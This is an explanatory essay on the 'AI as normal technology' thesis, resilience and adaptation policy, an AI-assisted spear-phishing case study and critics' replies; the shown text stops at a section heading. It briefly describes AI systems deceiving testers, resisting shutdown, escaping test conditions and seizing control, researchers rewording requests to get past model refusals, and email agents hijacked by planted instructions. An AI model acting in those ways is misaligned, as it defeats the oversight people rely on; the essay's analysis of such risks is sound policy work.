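# Resilience and adaptation as AI policy: the agenda of "AI as normal technology"

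## What "AI as normal technology" claims, and where policy comes in

"AI as normal technology" is a view of artificial intelligence that Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in an April 2025 essay of the same name. They hold that AI is a powerful tool that people can keep under control, and that its effects will spread through society over decades, as those of electricity and the internet did. They conclude that governments should prepare society to withstand harms from AI and, with few exceptions, should not restrict who may build or obtain capable models. Their opponents think AI may soon become more capable than the people who make it, and many of them want much tighter control over it.

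Narayanan directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where Kapoor is a doctoral candidate, according to AI as Normal Technology's *About* page. They also wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a book about dubious and harmful uses of AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research center at Columbia University, published the 2025 essay.

In "AI as normal technology", "normal" means that AI belongs with other powerful general-purpose technologies and that their history is a good guide to it. The word has caused trouble from the start. In a 2026 interview, Narayanan told the writer Yascha Mounk that he expects a transformation perhaps on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolutions. Mounk fairly replied that something on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal.

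### Description, prediction, prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor mean three things by "AI as normal technology." They describe today's AI as a tool, and think that comparing it to a humanlike mind does little to explain its effects on society. They predict that this will stay true for the foreseeable future. They also recommend treating AI as something people can and should control, without needing drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough.

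"AI as normal technology" (2025) presents its prediction as the median outcome and assigns no probabilities. It also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. That is a large exclusion for a theory that deals extensively with catastrophic risk.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) restates the thesis more simply. A long causal chain runs from a gain in AI capability to an effect on society. Benefits and harms arise when people use AI, not when they develop it, so people can intervene at many points along the chain. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI systems began improving themselves, because many of the limits on what such systems can do lie outside the systems. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

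The guide also announced a book, which the authors planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027. In September 2026 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, still listed the essay as one they were expanding into their next book, and gave no publisher or release date.

### Why the authors expect decades

The forecast depends on distinguishing four things that people lump together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. Innovation is building products and applications with those methods. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which for a disruptive technology can require firms, laws and social norms to change.

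In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide deck hosted by the World Bank, Narayanan divides diffusion into two steps. He gives each stage its own measure and its own set of factors that slow it.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks, i.e. standard tests | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test whether people work better with the product | A capable model is not yet a reliable product |
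| Diffusion: early use | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn |
| Diffusion: reorganization | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

A high test score is evidence only about the top row. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering bar exam questions.

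The main historical example is the electrification of factories. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity's benefits still did not show up in the productivity figures. Factory owners who brought in electric power gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers. Each industry had to learn how to do this by experiment.

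Narayanan and Kapoor see the same loop in AI, with use teaching developers what to fix and the fixes allowing wider use. The loop is slower when mistakes do more harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by driving and collecting data, but this took more than two decades because nobody could responsibly let them make millions of errors on public roads. The 2025 essay also describes a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health-software company Epic, that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of the inputs in those tests was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly identifying cases that doctors had already begun to treat.

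The evidence on ordinary use is more mixed than the tone of "AI as normal technology" suggests. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The same study found that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer, with 40% using it within two years, compared with 20% within three years for the PC. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a PC cost far more than a chatbot and that the comparison ignores hours of use. That is reasonable, but it shows only that AI adoption may have been slower, depending on the measure. The survey is also old by the standards of this field.

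Their newer example is software engineering, where both capability and adoption have gone furthest. Narayanan told Mounk that AI now writes most of the code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He attributes this to writing code having been only about a third of the job. People still decide what to build, check the result, install it and take responsibility for it. Mounk asked why firms built around AI from the start wouldn't automate those parts too over the next three to ten years. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with critics who accept his timescale but expect a larger transformation by the end of it.

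### The superintelligence view

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against the view that AI may soon become highly autonomous, more capable than people and hard to control. The argument for that view is roughly as follows. AI capabilities have risen quickly, and there is no obvious reason for them to stop at the human level. AI research is intellectual work, so AI systems could at some point do it, and each generation could then help build a better one (recursive self-improvement). People might give such a system a badly specified goal. Acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown would serve almost any goal, so a capable enough system might do both. It might also behave well during testing but stop doing so once it had enough power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. People usually make a technology safe by fixing it after it fails, but that might not work in this case, because the first serious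 failure might be irreversible.

People can hold this view without being certain about dates. The blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #195*, in late 2026, that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but that they also might not. Recent events have given the worry more weight. The Indian Express' *From the Opinions Editor* column noted in September 2026 that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reported AI agents (systems that take actions by themselves, such as running programs, to complete a task) escaping their test conditions. These reports don't show that superintelligence is near, but they cast some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's remark in the guide that controlling AI without first solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

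Both camps accept that AI capabilities may keep growing, but they disagree about where to intervene to prevent a loss of human control. People who hold the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they focus on alignment, which means making a system act as its makers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment can be relied on to keep humans in control, so they want to limit the power people give AI systems through audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs.

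The superintelligence view also makes nonproliferation attractive. The term comes from nuclear arms control, and here it means policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples include licenses for building or distributing models, export controls on the chips needed to train them, and bans on open-weight models. A government can watch the companies that hold the frontier models (the most capable at a given time) if there are only a few of them.

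Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that the developer sets during training. They can then run the model on their own machines and alter it, and the developer can no longer withdraw it or restrict its use. Most leading Chinese developers release their best models this way. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation as a general approach, mainly because they think that governments could not enforce it and that it would leave society depending on a few points of failure.

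### Slow adoption does not mean slow attacks

"AI as normal technology" argues roughly that AI will spread slowly, so we have time to deal with its effects on jobs and economic growth, but it does not make the same argument about deliberate misuse.

If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, a hospital that wants to benefit from it has to choose a product, test it against its own systems, train staff and find the money. A criminal who wants to break into the hospital needs access to the model and enough skill to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption.

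Their argument about misuse therefore rests on the offense-defense balance, which is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. The flaw-finding model is useful to both sides. Defenders gain more if the hospital's software suppliers run it first and send out repairs that the hospital installs, but attackers gain more if the suppliers are slow. The speed of economic change doesn't determine which of these happens, and the answer can differ between computer security and, say, biological weapons.

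Slow diffusion still helps prevent accidents, since an airline or a bank that adopts AI cautiously has time to catch failures while the stakes are low. "AI as normal technology" argues that it also guards against runaway AI, because organizations will not give a system consequential decisions before it has proved itself on lesser ones. Neither effect restrains a person who wants to do damage. Slow diffusion can even make misuse worse, because most defenders are organizations, and slow adoption delays their defenses.

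So a reader can accept one half of the thesis and reject the other, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay prompted their reply of May 2026, agrees with them about the labor market. He cites average GDP growth, unemployment below five percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. But he is far more worried about cyberattacks and biological risks, and he thinks AI is abnormal enough to justify restrictions on what companies may release. His economic figures give him no reason to worry less about these risks, because unemployment statistics don't measure whether a new model helps attackers more than defenders.

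### What the authors want governments to do

They call their program resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt. In the 2025 essay they sort the measures into four categories, partly by whether a measure would still help if the superintelligence view proved right. Grouped by purpose instead, the proposals fall into three kinds.

One proposal in "AI as normal technology" is to strengthen institutions. The paper calls on governments to protect the foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labor markets, to hire more people with technical expertise, to improve the public's understanding of AI, and to cooperate more across borders. Much of this would be worth doing even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, which the paper presents as an advantage.

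Another is to defend attack surfaces, the points at which someone can attack a system. The standard example in "AI as normal technology" is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords. A model that helps to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, because that depends on what the sender does with it. The better protections apply where the message is received, such as mail filters, browser warnings, operating systems that block unauthorized access, and staff who can recognize phishing. For biological weapons, the equivalent places to defend are the suppliers of dangerous materials and equipment. The paper argues that safeguards inside models deter casual wrongdoers, but that society should not depend on them.

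The remaining task for policy is to reduce uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the two camps to agree soon, and they think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too poorly supported to guide policy. They want governments to fund research into how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, require developers of high-stakes systems to disclose more, collect reports of failures, and protect employees who reveal them.

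## How an AI capability becomes harm, and where society can step in

Narayanan and Kapoor's program only works if society can intervene at many points between a capable model and the people it might hurt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi, Hilary Greaves, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, 2024) identifies those points. The paper doesn't rely on the normal technology view. It covers AI systems that approach or exceed human abilities, and one of its examples is loss of control.

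### From capability to impact

Bernardi and colleagues break the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, and it diffuses, meaning other people get access to it. Someone then uses it in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident. That use leads to an initial harm, which leads to a wider impact, such as deaths, economic losses or damage to national security.

Their running example is spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person. A criminal uses a general-purpose model to automate messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs if a message gets the criminal into the company's systems. The impact comes later, if the criminal sells what he finds to a foreign state, which uses it to copy a weapon or learn how to defeat it.

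Governments and developers can influence how an AI capability is developed and how widely it spreads. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, release it in stages, or let people use it only through the developer's own servers. Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying interventions. They define adaptation as reducing "the expected negative impacts" that come "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". A policy therefore counts as adaptation only if it would reduce harm without changing the model or who can use it.

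The distinction comes from climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means measures such as building flood defenses. The other analogy is road safety. According to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay that accompanies the paper, road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits, new attitudes to drunk driving, seatbelts and airbags all helped. The analogy is a bit loose, because an airbag is part of the car, rather like a safeguard inside a model.

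Adaptation comes in three kinds:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly.
- Defense makes the initial harm less likely, or smaller, when someone does use the AI harmfully.
- Remedy limits the impact once the initial harm has occurred.

Criminal penalties belong under avoidance because the threat of punishment can deter people before they commit a crime, even though courts impose the penalties afterward. A remedy can in principle cancel the whole impact. For example, if workers who lost their jobs to AI received more in compensation than they used to earn, they would be better off financially.

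Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside limits on capabilities, and they say their main worry about the paper is that people will read it as a case for dropping those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, generally reject nonproliferation. The chain from capability to harm doesn't show which view is right.

### Spear phishing, link by link

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that carries out the whole attack. It searches the web for information about a target, compiles a profile, writes and sends a personalized email, and records whether the target clicks the link. They tested it on 101 people, recruited mainly around universities and randomly divided into four groups.

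| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

These figures are rough because each group had only about 25 people, who had signed up expecting targeted marketing emails. They also measure clicks rather than stolen passwords. Profitability may matter more than click rates, since Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the attacker has many targets.

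**Development and diffusion.** The safeguards inside the models did little to stop this. Heiding and colleagues got around them by rewording their requests and trying again, and the models never refused to research a target. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often, but stricter refusals would also block some honest marketing email.

**Use.** Avoidance here means giving attackers less information and making them afraid of getting caught. *Phishing attacks*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises organizations to publish only what visitors to their websites need and to check what their suppliers reveal about them. Publishing less makes it harder for customers and colleagues to reach people, and it still leaves a lot exposed. Heiding and colleagues' tool usually stopped after reading two to five sources, such as social media and personal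 websites, and it found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases. Laws against fraud also help, but mostly against criminals the police can reach.

**Initial harm.** Most of the defenses work at this stage, starting with the mail filter. NCSC notes that if the filter sends every suspicious message to a junk folder, employees have to sort through the folder and may still click on something bad, but if it blocks them all, some genuine mail is lost. AI may improve the filter. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the result is compatible with a filter that blocks one genuine message in ten, which few companies would accept.

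Some messages get past any filter, so companies also train their staff. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports on a year-long program of fake phishing emails with immediate feedback. The program cut the rate at which employees fell for the emails by 52% within six to eight months, and the rate settled at around 4.2%. At that rate, an attacker who gets one message to each of 4,000 employees will still fool about 170 of them. New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during onboarding periods but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks.

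Other evidence on training is less encouraging. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) notes that earlier studies reached contradictory results and that training can leave employees overconfident. CREST, a British center for security research, found that forcing people to take training right after they failed a test made them more anxious, hurt their performance at work and struck them as unfair. NCSC warns that employees who fear punishment will hide their mistakes, so the company loses an early warning.

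Other defenses work after the click. Multi-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity, so a stolen password is not enough to get into an account. Staff can confirm payment requests by phone. Companies can also limit what each account can do, though an attacker who gets into one can still do whatever its owner could. These measures all slow honest work a little every day.

NCSC's *Multi-layered phishing mitigations* (2024) gives figures for a real campaign against a financial company with around 4,000 staff. The attackers sent 1,800 malicious emails, of which 50 reached an inbox. Employees clicked on 14, and one of those installed malware (harmful software).

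If better-written emails had led employees to click on 54% of the 50 messages, as in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, there would have been 27 clicks and, at the same rate of infection per click, about two infections. If the filter had instead let through 10% of the 1,800 emails, with the other rates unchanged, there would have been between three and four infections. These estimates are rough, since an email good enough to fool people may also be better at getting past filters, but they suggest that a company shouldn't rely mainly on its employees to spot fakes.

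**Impact.** Once an attacker is in, the company can reset passwords, remove malware and follow an incident plan, which works better if staff have practiced it. Insurance can repay stolen money. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest that the arms manufacturer keep some false documents on its servers, to mislead anyone who buys stolen files. These measures cost money every year, even in years without an attack, and they can't undo some harms, such as a foreign government learning a weapon design.

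### Elections, infrastructure and AI decision-makers

Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to three other risks. They present these cases as an aid to brainstorming and make no claim about how likely the risks are or how well the measures would work.

| Risk | Avoidance | Defense | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation with generative AI | Criminalize interference; make social media users prove they are human | Public awareness; records of where an image came from; AI detection tools | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new election |
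| AI-assisted cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | International agreements on prosecution; better detection of intruders | AI tools that find and fix flaws; information sharing | Compensation; backup systems; repair drills |
| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limits on automating high-stakes decisions | Human approval; audits; protection for whistleblowers | Removal of harmful AI decision-makers; shared incident reports |

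In the election case, the initial harm is that voters believe a falsehood they would not otherwise have believed. This is hard to observe, which makes it hard to use the remedy of rerunning the election. Countries including Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections for various reasons, but a government that did so because of AI-generated lies would need strong evidence that the lies had mattered.

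The infrastructure case is simpler, since people notice when the power goes out. The threat is a small terrorist group that could not previously have attacked a power grid and has less to fear from retaliation than a state does. Some of the best remedies have nothing to do with AI, such as backup power for hospitals, which helps whether a terrorist or a storm cuts the supply.

AI decision-makers can cause harm without anyone intending it. A company or ministry finds that an AI system makes decisions faster or better than its staff, and gives it more of them to make. Eventually the system's work becomes too complicated for people to check, so they use another AI system to audit it. Bernardi and colleagues think this could end in catastrophe if the systems' goals conflict with human ones. They propose that government agencies break up harmful AI decision-makers, much as antitrust agencies act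 against corporations.

### The adaptation cycle

Someone has to work out which of these measures to adopt, and to revise them as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or makes worse.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Put the appropriate ones in place and measure whether they work.

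Then the cycle starts again. They define resilience as society's capacity to keep this cycle going, which is narrower than the everyday sense of withstanding harm.

In the phishing example, a company would find out how AI is changing the attacks on it, compare options such as a better filter and more training, adopt one and check the results. NCSC points out that if a company judges the results by how few problems its employees report, they have a reason to keep quiet. It suggests counting how many people reported a phishing email as well as how many clicked.

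Bernardi and colleagues expect the last step to be especially difficult. Governments took decades to act on smoking after the danger was widely understood. Companies, officials and the public have to agree on what the problem is, institutions need money and expertise, and some measures require several countries to cooperate. AI also moves faster than tobacco did. This is one reason Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release. It acts on diffusion, so it isn't adaptation by their definition, but it gives everyone else more time to adapt.

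### Measuring resilience

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to estimate how resilient a country already is, based on its vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability means the background conditions that make a country easier to hurt, such as heavy dependence on digital services. Coping capacity is what the country can call on right after a shock, such as emergency services and stockpiles of medicine. Adaptive capacity consists of longer-term policies, such as training more security specialists or requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

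Nobody can measure these directly, so Gandhi and colleagues define each one, consider how it would affect the outcome of an attack, and then choose measurable proxies that should correlate with it. Hospital beds per person are a proxy for the capacity of the health system, and infant mortality for the health of the population. They use the number of developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals, but this is a weak proxy because most programmers aren't security specialists. There is also little data on past AI-driven shocks with which to test whether any of the proxies predict how well a country would cope.

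Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks in Australia. The cyber indicators were mixed. One international index put Australia in its top tier, but only 15% of Australian government entities met the required security practices in 2024. Among businesses with ten or more employees, 30.5% had experienced a cyberattack, compared with an average of about 20% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australian businesses may be easier to attack, or they may be better at noticing attacks.

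The assessment does not attempt an overall score. The main difficulty was the lack of a baseline, since there was no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable results for other countries. The assessment does identify some gaps, such as the lack of any requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Finding such gaps is probably the best use of the framework for now.

They left out loss of control because they thought the definitions needed to assess it were still too undeveloped. The framework therefore can't yet help with the risk on which the normal technology and superintelligence views disagree most. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted the framework to companies. It emphasizes that resilience is always resilience to a particular threat, so a country with excellent computer security might still handle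 an epidemic badly.

### What governments know about whether it works

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on resilience in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Kapoor and Narayanan are among the contributors. The report groups measures by whether they help to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it, or adapt so that the next one does less damage. (Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" more broadly.) For example, multi-factor authentication helps an organization resist cyberattacks, dividing its network into separate parts helps it absorb them, offline backups help it recover, and incident reports help it adapt.

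The report finds that current resilience efforts are "uneven and largely untested" overall. Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not. For most measures, there is little concrete evidence that they work against AI risks, and the report's examples mostly come from older threats that did not involve AI. There is some reason for optimism, because research on disasters, health and climate suggests that resilience measures reduce vulnerability and help with recovery.

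They also have little funding. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, awarded grants worth up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint fund of $2 million. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes this money is meant to support.

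Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that nonproliferation would work, but most of the alternatives are still untested. This is a real problem for their argument, though critics of resilience can't assume that untested measures are ineffective.

### Where the model is weak

The chain works best when one person harms another at a particular time, but many harms from AI may not fit that pattern. Bernardi and colleagues admit that AI's role in causing harm is often indirect and much harder to predict than that of cigarettes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise expects some disruptions to be discrete harms and others to cascade through society. One example is the "liar's dividend", in which a politician can dismiss a real video as fake because voters know that AI can fake one. No particular fake video causes this, so there is no single culprit to deter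 and no obvious moment to step in.

Defenses can also fail because of something outside the chain that planners mapped. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work. Bengio and colleagues use this example to show that one system's resilience can depend on another's.

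Irreversible harms are a more serious difficulty because they can't be remedied, which leaves only avoidance and defense. The adaptation cycle is also less useful against them, since it relies on trying something, measuring the result and doing better next time. Bernardi and colleagues recognize that AI could cause permanent damage before society has time to respond. Yet their remedy for loss of control assumes that people could still remove the AI systems from power, which people who hold the superintelligence view doubt.

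*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) raises the possibility that a government would have to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system that had escaped human control. Society would then need to withstand the response as well as the incident. Backup power and offline records therefore have a role even in the superintelligence view's worst cases. They would not help once recovery was impossible, but they could make it less disruptive to act before that point.

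Attackers also adapt. Heiding and colleagues showed this by accident while preparing their ordinary scam email. Mail programs kept blocking it, so the researchers gradually made it less suspicious until every program they tested let it through. A criminal can do the same, and faster with AI. AI defenses also give attackers a new target. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), AI agents handling email failed more than 97% of the time under instructions designed to make them fail. A defense's success rate this year is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work next year.

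The definition of adaptation treats the spread of AI as fixed, but good defenses may cause AI to spread further. Bernardi and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a well-defended society can safely allow more open models and benefit from them. They also say that adaptation should not be used to justify riskier releases, but a developer could still cite those defenses to justify one. Total harm could then rise even though every defense worked as intended.

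## Why the authors prefer resilience to restriction, and what critics answer

The chain from capability to harm shows where society can act, but it doesn't settle whether governments should also restrict the models. Bernardi and colleagues would do both. Narayanan and Kapoor would restrict very little, for four reasons:

1. Experts will keep disagreeing about AI's future, so governments should choose policies that hold up if one side is wrong and that people with different values can accept.
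2. A model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful, so the main defenses against misuse have to be downstream of it.
3. Nonproliferation is hard to enforce, concentrates power and creates single points of failure.
4. Resilience spreads protection across society, so that no single failure is decisive.

A reader could accept some of these claims without accepting the others. For example, someone could agree that models are bad at detecting intent and still want governments to license the most capable ones.

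### Policy for people who disagree

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe two entrenched camps. People who worry about an AI catastrophe have long been organizing, while their opponents came together in 2024, largely during a fight over an AI safety bill in California. Narayanan and Kapoor would like a less polarized debate, but they don't expect evidence to unite the camps, which also differ in how they form beliefs.

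Narayanan and Kapoor think that compromise, which is how politicians often respond to disagreement, won't work here because the two futures call for opposite policies. Governments would concentrate control over AI to stop a superintelligence, but to stop people from using AI for terrorism or exploitation, they would try to prevent that concentration, which often means making powerful AI more widely available.

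A policymaker could also weight each policy's possible costs and benefits by their probability, add them up, and pick the policy with the highest total. An outcome with value *U* and a 10% chance of happening, for example, would count as 0.1 × *U*. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, which car insurers have, or a precise model, which poker players have. Nobody has either for an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

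"AI as Normal Technology" proposes two tests for policy. A policy should be robust, meaning that it helps, or at least does no harm, even if its main assumptions are wrong. It should also be acceptable to people with a wide range of values. A further principle comes from liberal political theory, that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a license to build a model limits freedom in a way that paying for better defenses does not.

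*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers that Narayanan and Kapoor apply their standards selectively. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to YR4, an asteroid that seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until astronomers took more measurements. They don't consider nuclear war speculative in this sense, but forecasters disagree about that risk too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. There is also no precise model of how AI might erode social trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to worry about. Rules against algorithmic discrimination,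 too, limit freedom on grounds that some people reject.

The AI Futures Project also brings up COVID-19. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups, one that extrapolated the growth in cases and another that thought the very bad scenarios unlikely but couldn't say exactly why. Governments that waited for proof acted too late. It's easy to pick a good example in hindsight, and the AI Futures Project also mentions a scare that came to nothing, over Halley's Comet in 1910. It argues only that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if the risk were zero.

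On this view, the fact that we can't quantify the risk supports neither camp. That seems right, and robustness is still a sensible test without the argument against probabilities. But robustness doesn't support all of Narayanan and Kapoor's program. Licensing could do harm if AI is normal, and releasing open-weight models could do harm if it isn't, so both policies fail the test. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer open release partly because they value liberty and partly because they expect AI to be normal, which is the belief in dispute.

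### What the model can't see

Narayanan and Kapoor made their argument about context in 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. In the phishing example, the malicious part is the linked web page or the attachment, which the model never sees. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about general biology, so a model that could never help him would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. A propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

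A developer could give the model more information about the user, such as his search history, which might help it guess whether he wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would make people less safe, because the model would hold private data that attackers could extract. It would also break a basic rule of computer security, that a program should have access only to what it needs for its task.

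Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. The essay originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the person consented. Many developers have their models refuse to generate any nudes, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider that tradeoff worthwhile, but they don't think the same of refusing to write any emails.

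This correction matters more than they seem to think. If honest users lose little when a model refuses everyone, the model doesn't need to know what each user intends. It is then useful to ask how much honest users would lose if the model refused to provide a given capability. By that measure, detailed help with making a pathogen more contagious may have more in common with nudes than with emails. Cullen (2024) replies similarly in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

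Developers also have information that their models lack. A company that runs a closed model can look back over hundreds of requests from one account and compare them with an attack that has since taken place. AI as Normal Technology describes this as far easier than building safety into the model and a notable potential advantage of closed models. Developers lose that advantage when they release the weights. So the argument from context supports downstream defense, but it also gives a reason to keep some models closed.

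Narayanan and Kapoor would decide such cases by marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws, but substantial risk when used to make intimate images of people without their consent. The first judgment may no longer hold, because models have become much better at finding flaws.

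Downstream defense also shifts work from AI developers to other people. For example, now that anyone can generate a realistic video, people have to learn not to treat realism as evidence that a video is authentic. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers morally owe part of the cost, because they profit from the beneficial uses, but concede that there is no legal mechanism to make developers pay.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the defenses against people misusing AI would also help against a misaligned system. The AI Futures Project disagrees most with this claim. It borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who says a good password will stop any attacker except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which nothing will stop. Intelligence agencies have good computer security, but they also check that their employees aren't secretly working for the other side. Similarly, the AI Futures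 Project wants developers to make sure that a very capable AI has no goal of harming people in the first place. It values monitoring and access controls in the early stages because they gain time, and it agrees that they might work indefinitely if AI stays about as capable as it is now.

### Why nonproliferation might fail

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is impractical because too many people already know how to build capable models. Many organizations publish their code, data and training methods. States and rich companies can afford to train models, and the cost keeps falling for everyone else. Criminals can ignore a licensing law. Governments could inspect the data centers where developers train models, but inspection becomes harder as training needs less computing power, so they would have to keep tightening the rules to get the same result.

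In May 2026 they compared AI with nuclear weapons in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Even nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. It could be enforced only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They think AI has no comparable bottleneck.

Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept American export controls on chips as a "modest intervention" about which reasonable people can disagree. But they don't expect the controls to keep a dangerous capability from the public, since open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, and they would use those months to build resilience.

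They also expect nonproliferation to create new dangers. If thousands of applications depend on the same model, a flaw in it exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines that all ran Microsoft Windows. If only a few companies may build frontier models, only their employees will have the deep access that some safety research needs. And a society that has relied on keeping AI scarce will be badly prepared if somebody steals a model's weights.

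More broadly, "AI as Normal Technology" describes nonproliferation as a mindset in which governments and model developers keep control instead of leaving it to the businesses and people who use AI. Its examples include making a model "forget" dangerous knowledge, preventing other developers from modifying it, letting the model decide what is safe, and giving it more access to personal data so that it can decide better. The paper argues that such measures make AI more autonomous and powerful, and so increase the risks they are supposed to reduce. This is plausible for the last two examples, but it's hard to see how forgetting how to make a pathogen would make a model more powerful.

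The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are attacking a policy almost nobody proposes. It doesn't want to ban open-source AI while leaving the big companies alone, and it expects those companies to reach dangerous capabilities long before open-source developers do. It has in mind rules for corporations and treaties between countries. For example, the United States and China could both slow down, or agree to keep chips away from rogue states. It thinks these measures would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment.

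It also doubts that a world with more widespread AI would be easier to govern in a crisis. A government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack, for example, would presumably rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This is a good reply to the claim that decentralization helps governments respond, but a weaker one to the worry about single points of failure, since a few large banks can also get into trouble together.

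Keeping a capability away from everyone permanently looks close to hopeless, as Narayanan and Kapoor persuasively argue. But a government can quickly slow down a few frontier companies if it wants to.

### Extraordinary intervention, and an early test

The May 2026 essay gives three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention:

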